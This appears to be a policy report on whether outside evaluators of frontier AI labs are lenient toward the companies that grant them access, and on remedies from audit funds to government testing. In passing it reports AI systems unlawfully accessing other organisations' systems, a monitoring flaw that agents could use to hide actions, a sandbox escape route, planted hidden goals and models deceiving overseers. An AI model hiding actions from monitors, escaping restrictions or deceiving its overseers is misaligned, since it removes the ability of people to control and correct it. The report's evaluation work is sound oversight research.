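METR takes no fee from AI companies but depends on them for access. That dependence has not always prevented criticism, since METR's recent reviews of Anthropic include some.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

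Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had announced employee-like access for METR's staff only days before the review appeared, so METR had something valuable to lose. But blocking the review would have undermined that announcement, which gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to tolerate criticism that week. The case is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when a review gets less public attention.

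Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used.

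OpenAI has received unwelcome findings too. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher there for a pilot review in July and August 2026. The researchers found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

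METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. If the risk was low each time, an honest reviewer and a lenient one would have reached the same verdict. These reviews show that METR will criticise a company's reasoning, but they can't show whether it would call a model dangerous when the company had called it safe.

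### Grounds for worry

The best-known dispute over lab money concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing this until that December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell them.

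OpenAI had agreed orally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke this promise. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of only about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, so its figure may have been correct. Still, Epoch AI published a result that its funder can't have welcomed. The secrecy about the funding is the more serious problem, because for weeks readers had no reason to ask whether the funding mattered.

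Other firms sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which has had OpenAI and Cohere as customers while running a private leaderboard. Such a firm has a financial reason to favour its clients, but the paper describes a simulation in which firms favoured their clients unintentionally.

In the simulation, two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the staff of two such firms. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the new models' replies to about 800 other prompts. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but 39% when Claude was. Its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, was 7 points above the other model's with GPT-4o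 as judge and 81 points below it with Claude.

Neither judge stood to gain anything, and the new models hadn't trained on the test prompts. Each judge apparently preferred answers that resembled its own. Human staff may do this less, since AI models are known to favour their own writing. But if people do it to some extent, a developer that buys data from a firm will do better on that firm's leaderboard, even when everyone there judges honestly and without knowing which model wrote each answer.

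An evaluator also depends on what a company's employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

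Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees now tell evaluators less, evaluators may miss problems and publish milder reports without deliberately softening their findings. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

The dismissals came in the same week that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, saying that the companies building AI weren't being nearly careful enough. Robinson had led the writing of the system card for OpenAI's Astra model. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the card is full of signs that something was badly wrong. Even a developer's own report can evidently contain alarming findings, so harsh passages in an outside report don't by themselves prove that the evaluator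 is independent.

Some critics think that personal ties matter more than money. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The post appeared in September 2026, and METR's reviews that October and November show that these ties don't prevent criticism. The reviews don't resolve SE Gyges's other objections, that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

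### What counts as a mild finding?

A low credit rating is bad news for the borrower, but an AI company may be pleased to hear that its model is dangerous, because dangerous capabilities are also impressive. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators who report that a model can scheme or plan support the developer's claim to be close to human-level AI. Similarly, a model that could help with cyberattacks must be good at computer security.

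Developers can encourage alarming findings by giving access to evaluators who test for dramatic abilities and by featuring the results in system cards. Evaluators also have an incentive to look for them, since frightening results attract attention. When Leicht wrote, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, no country required a model to achieve particular test results before release, so an alarming result did the developer little harm. The argument would be weaker wherever a regulator could use such a result to block a release.

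METR's study of how fast Anthropic is progressing shows how hard it can be to classify a finding as critical or mild. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Someone worried about AI would read the estimate as a warning that there is less time to prepare, while an investor could read it as a reason to buy shares.

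Anyone who compares evaluators should therefore score at least three kinds of finding separately:

| Subject of the finding | Invented example | What the developer would probably prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can break into a well-defended network | Hard to say, since the finding may attract both customers and regulators |
| Misbehaviour | The model concealed its mistakes in 5% of tasks | A lower rate |
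| The company's safeguards | Staff reviewed only a tenth of the alerts from their monitoring system | A better record |

Giving each report a single score for how alarming it is can hide an evaluator's bias. A paid evaluator might please the client by exaggerating a model's abilities and judging the company's safeguards too leniently. The first raises the score and the second lowers it, so the two can cancel out.

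Findings about misbehaviour are the most useful for detecting leniency, but they also need careful scoring. Leicht points out that people interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a model deceives its overseers after being told to pursue a goal at all costs, some readers will conclude that it is deceptive and others that it followed instructions. Headlines also tend to present a 1% rate much like a 50% rate. To compare reports fairly, researchers would have to record the rate of deception and the test conditions, not just whether a report describes deception.

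### Why published reports are a selected sample

A company can influence what the public learns from a review. OpenAI received a 61-page report from its pilot review with METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary. The two evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't check how well the redacted evidence supports those conclusions, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

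Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could also make it.

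Redactions can also make a company look better to readers than it did to the evaluator. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report.

If an evaluator finds a weak argument and the company fixes it, the final review will also be milder, even though the evaluator did its job well. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February 11 version and one of the revised March 3 version. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, because it expected Anthropic to change the report it had reviewed. Readers can compare each pair of reviews, but an evaluator that published only the second would look more lenient than it was.

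A simple example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose two groups of evaluators are equally strict, and each writes 100 reports, of which 50 are critical. Developers can veto the first group's reports, and they block 20 of the critical ones. The first group's published reports are then critical in 30 cases out of 80, or 37.5%, compared with 50% for the second group. The first group appears to be lenient, although its members never softened a word. (The veto may also make evaluators more cautious while they write, which would be real leniency but would look exactly the same from outside.)

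According to Shlegeris, METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to make the four participating companies very hard to compare. A company is more willing to share secrets if it can't come last in a public ranking. The approach may have helped, since METR could say that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But outside researchers can't use the report to test whether METR was gentler with companies that gave it more.

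### How researchers could test for leniency

A good test would have two teams evaluate the same model with the same access, questions, time and fee. One team would work under a contract the developer could choose to renew, and the other would get its fee from a fund the developer didn't control. The researchers running the test would assign the teams to these arrangements at random. Both teams would give the researchers their full reports before the developer saw them, so that vetoes and redactions couldn't affect the comparison.

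People who didn't know how each team was funded would then score the severity of the findings, with separate scores for ability, misbehaviour and safeguards. Clues to the funding, such as thanks to a sponsor, would first have to be removed from the reports. Scores should be compared only between similar kinds of work. Shlegeris distinguishes evaluators who produce new facts, for instance by attacking a monitoring system, from those who assess evidence the company supplies. The first kind of report may list a dozen flaws while the second judges one argument, regardless of who pays.

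The researchers could judge whether milder reports were wrong by checking them against failures that come to light later. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material to share with METR. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

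The fourth incident shows why researchers should use such failures with care. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March, after the incident but before anyone had noticed it. Missing it doesn't make the review lenient, because METR was judging the risk of sabotage, and the incident happened because an evaluation partner's test, meant to be a simulation, had mistakenly given the model real internet access. A later failure should count against an evaluator only if it had examined the relevant system and could have found the problem. Companies that search harder will also find more failures, so a simple count would make the evaluators of the most open companies look worst.

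The researchers would also need more reports than now exist. Suppose independently funded evaluators seriously criticise a company's safeguards in 50% of their reports, and lab-funded evaluators do so in 30%. A study would need about 186 reports, 93 from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 2026 funding map covers only about 166 outside evaluations, many of which wouldn't be relevant.

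Those 166 evaluations also provide less information than 166 independent ones would, because many come from the same evaluators. If each evaluator had contributed ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two by the same evaluator, the 166 would provide only about as much information as 59 independent evaluations. Even if those 59 were split evenly between the two groups, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a fall from 50% to about 16%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take nearly 1,600 independent evaluations per group.

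Fewer reports would be needed if a lab-funded team and an independently funded team both assessed each model, because differences between models would no longer blur the comparison. Suppose that only the independently funded team criticised the safeguards for 22% of models, only the lab-funded team did for 2%, and the two agreed on the rest. About 45 models, and so 90 reports, would then be enough to detect the same difference of 20 percentage points. Scoring severity on a scale, instead of marking each report as critical or not, could reduce the number further.

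Researchers could also plant known flaws in a test copy of a company's monitoring system instead of waiting for real failures. They could then compare how many flaws each team recorded in its working notes with how many it reported to the client. If paid teams recorded as many flaws as the others but reported fewer, that would suggest leniency rather than lack of skill. The teams would have to believe that the flaws were real, and a developer would have to agree to the exercise.

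## Which remedies could be used for AI evaluation?

Most of the remedies now proposed for AI evaluation have been tried in other fields, though the evidence on several of them comes from only one or two studies.

| Remedy | Where it was tried | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the conflict | Coin-jar experiment | Conflicted advisers raised their advice by a further $4, on jars worth about $18 |
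| Banning side services | US company audits after 2002 | The link between fees and poor accounts weakened in several studies, perhaps for other reasons |
| Rotation | Company audits | Most older studies found no clear benefit, while some later ones are more favourable |
| Settlements and fines | Credit rating agencies | No visible change in favours to clients by the end of 2016, after S&P had paid $1.375 billion |
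| Payment by investors | Credit ratings | No consistent gain in accuracy, and some investors want generous ratings too |
| Assignment by a regulator, with the company still paying | South Korean company audits | Studies disagree, and either a modest benefit or none is possible |
| Random assignment, pay from a pool and back-checks | Pollution audits in Gujarat | False passes fell by about 80% |
| Preregistration | Trials of psychiatric drugs | The sponsor's advantage was close to zero in preregistered trials and 0.19 standard deviations in others, a weakly significant difference |

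The Gujarat reform had by far the clearest effect, but it would probably achieve less among AI evaluators because they mostly do the work they report.

The main proposals for AI would divide the client's four powers differently:

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays it | Who sets scope and access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory common fund | The fund | The fund, from a levy on developers | The evaluator, with an oversight body's approval | Set rules, with only a formal statement for the public |
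| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The law guarantees access | The developer redacts, but an official can review this |
| Compulsory insurance | Probably the insurer | Probably the insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, as a condition of cover | Not settled |
| Independence rules | The developer | The developer | Mostly the auditor | The auditor and developer, with redactions |
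| Government testing | The government | The government | The government | The government |

### A common fund

Under a 2025 plan published on Tech Policy Press, AI companies would put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. For a leading company, this would be between $10 million and $50 million a year, roughly what a large American company pays its auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money.

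A voluntary fund is vulnerable because a company can stop paying into it. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory. A fund administrator would collect fees from developers, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the assignment of evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the work, with nothing extra for finding more failures, since a bonus would encourage them to exaggerate. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developer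 nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat.

Evaluators would then depend on the fund, which may itself prefer cheap or uncontroversial work. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that assignments reflect reviews of evaluators' past work as well as their prices, and that a public body approve the fund's budget. But the SEC's cut to the PCAOB's budget shows that a compulsory levy doesn't guarantee enough money if officials can reduce it. Also, most of the bodies this plan needs don't exist yet.

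### Licensed verifiers that developers hire

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to check for them. Each AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations. She argues that private specialists know the technology better than legislators and can update their methods faster.

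Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public learned of the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. They support the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that would make the largest developers retain a licensed verifier. (Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model.)

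The bill would take away some of the developer's powers. Developers would have to give the verifier the records, systems and staff interviews it reasonably needs. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before the government saw it. An official could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings, although the bill doesn't require that a different verifier do it.

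AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Supporters, including Fathom, reply that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

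This threat, like a rating agency's fear for its reputation, works only if someone is likely to discover a lenient verdict. If only a catastrophe would expose the verdict, the chance of discovery is probably too low. Frequent repeat assessments could raise that chance enough, but the bill leaves them to the official's discretion.

The bill also weakens the threat of lawsuits, which is one likely reason that company auditors look less biased than rating agencies. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be needed to persuade small nonprofits to do this work, since one large claim could bankrupt them, but it makes the repeat assessments more important.

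The standard also leaves room for unintentional bias. The verifier must judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and careful people could easily disagree about that.

### Compulsory liability insurance

The same AI Frontiers article instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that accepts a lenient assessment loses its own money. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage it would be liable for. An insurer must charge $20 million a year to break even. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 1% and the insurer charges $10 million, it loses $10 million a year on average.

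Insurers also have reasons to reduce risks as well as measure them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and that an insurer benefits from any accident it prevents after selling a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist trace the idea back to a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. (Trout and Dattani have a commercial interest, since both have worked at the AI Underwriting Company.)

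One objection is that insurers may not be able to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. Freedman and Hadfield think licensed verifiers would give insurers the evidence they lack. If so, insurance would complement outside evaluation, and the insurer, rather than the developer, could hire the evaluator.

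A harder problem is that an AI disaster could cost far more than any insurance policy covers. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the damage. Removing a 1% yearly risk of that disaster is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million to the insurer.

Two proposals are meant to raise the limit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. The developer pays the buyers interest, but they can lose the money they put up if a defined disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges developers according to their risk, but concedes that even governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

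Insurers may not always want strict assessments, either. If regulators used AI evaluations to decide how much capital an AI insurer must hold, the insurer could gain from lenient evaluations, as life insurers gain from generous bond ratings.

### Independence rules borrowed from auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules under which the developer would still choose and pay its auditor, at least for now. A lead auditor couldn't own shares in the developer, and the audit firm couldn't sell it consulting. Staff would have to wait before moving between the two firms. Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen an investigation if they found something unexpected.

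Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If every client pays the same, an auditor needs ten clients to meet the first limit and seven to meet the second. They doubt that there are enough frontier developers for this, so they suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI.

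These rules are probably the easiest remedy to introduce because company auditors already follow similar ones. They should help with the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor would still know that it could lose the next contract over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues accept this and want research on other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers or a regulator's fund, but they recommend none yet because there is so little evidence on how well these work.

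### Testing by governments

A government can take all four powers from the developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand as much access for them as the developer's own employees have. This can include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the experts were testing. It must consider an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can argue that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but they can't choose a replacement.

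But governments have their own interests. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about AI models with hidden loyalties, trained to favour a particular person or group. In the United States, the government bodies able to test for this belong to the executive branch, which might want a model to favour it. The executive branch also controls export licences for chips, can bring antitrust cases and awards contracts to AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed deals with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each.

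Dillingham and colleagues propose that Congress set up its own technical team. A second evaluator that answers to someone else would make it harder for either evaluator to hide a problem, even though Congress has political interests too. Government testers could still be lenient towards a company the government relies on, or harsh towards one it dislikes, so their reports need outside checks as much as those of private testers do.

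Governments could also do the most sensitive evaluations themselves and leave the rest to others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers nine criteria for deciding whether government, its contractors, grant-funded outsiders or AI companies should develop a particular test.

### Why AI is harder to check than pollution

In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney a couple of weeks later and measure the same gases. Repeating an evaluation in this way is harder with AI for several reasons.

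A rule that excluded every evaluator with a connection to the AI companies would leave very few, because the field is small and many evaluators share friends and professional networks with the companies' employees. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

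Outside evaluators also need the developer's help to know what to look for. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors who had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only question the model didn't. A law can require a company to give access, but an evaluator can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a verdict, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

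AI evaluation also lacks an agreed measurement that a second team could repeat. Brundage and colleagues report that no accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI are detailed enough. Two honest teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do.

A second team can check some findings quite precisely. Suppose one team runs 1,000 trials and finds that a model deceives its user in 5% of them. If the second team runs another 1,000 with the same prompts and settings, chance alone will rarely make the two results differ by more than about two percentage points. A judgement that catastrophic risk is low has no such margin of error, so a second team can only say whether it agrees.

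Models also change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading lab's releases at about two months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. But unlike a chimney, a model can be copied exactly. If the developer keeps a copy of the model that the first team tested, along with the surrounding software and safeguards, the second team can test the same system months later.

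### Random assignment with one test in five repeated

Suppose a fund covers eight developers that each release five models a year, and every model needs five tests, which makes 200 tests a year. For each test, the fund lists the qualified evaluation teams, removes any with a conflict of interest and picks one at random. The developer must keep a copy of what it gave the team. The fund waits until the team has filed its report, then draws again to decide whether a second team will repeat the test. Each test has a one in five chance of being repeated.

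If a test costs $200,000, the 200 tests cost $40 million and the 40 repeats another $8 million. The total of $48 million comes to $6 million per developer, less than the Tech Policy Press plan would raise from a leading company. If each test takes four people three weeks, the scheme would need about 64 people full-time. This looks feasible but would take up a noticeable share of the few hundred specialists. Repeating a long embedded review would cost much more.

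If the second team has an 80% chance of noticing that the first was too lenient, an evaluator that deliberately softens one report has a 16% chance of being caught. The chance of being caught at least once rises to 58% for five softened reports and 83% for ten. The scheme would therefore usually miss a single softened report, but would probably catch an evaluator that did this repeatedly. Evaluators would also have less reason to be lenient, because the developer couldn't reward them with the next contract.

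Honest teams will sometimes disagree. If repeat tests made 5% of honest results look too lenient, the fund would wrongly suspect roughly two evaluators a year. It should send disputed results to a third team and act only when an evaluator's results repeatedly look too lenient.

The scheme would work least well in narrow specialities. Suppose only three evaluators can test for biological weapons risks and one has a conflict of interest. The other two will then always check each other's work, and each may go easy on the other, hoping for the same treatment. A government institute could repeat the evaluations in such fields.

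A repeat evaluation would also often come too late to affect the model's release. A three-week test followed by a three-week repeat takes six weeks, by which time the developer may be close to releasing its next model. The repeat could still show which evaluators to trust with later releases.

### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to House committees on July 23, 2026 and was pending there. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027. If it became law, it would prevent states from imposing their own audit rules for catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the laws the act targets.

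That law, signed in July 2026, is the first in the country to make large AI developers undergo outside audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits will be yearly from 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, so officials may know little more than the public does.

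California's SB 813, signed in September, is voluntary. Its text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating verifiers. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the amount doesn't depend on the findings. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to an approved standard will count as evidence but won't settle the case. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

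Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certification could help a company in court. Virginia has only ordered a study. None of these state laws stops a developer from choosing and paying its evaluator.

The European Union has gone further by giving the Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, this power took effect on August 2, 2026, and detailed rules on experts and access followed on August 10. The Commission doesn't have to test every model, and the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice for routine evaluations. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign the code must get independent outside evaluations, at least when they can find qualified evaluators.
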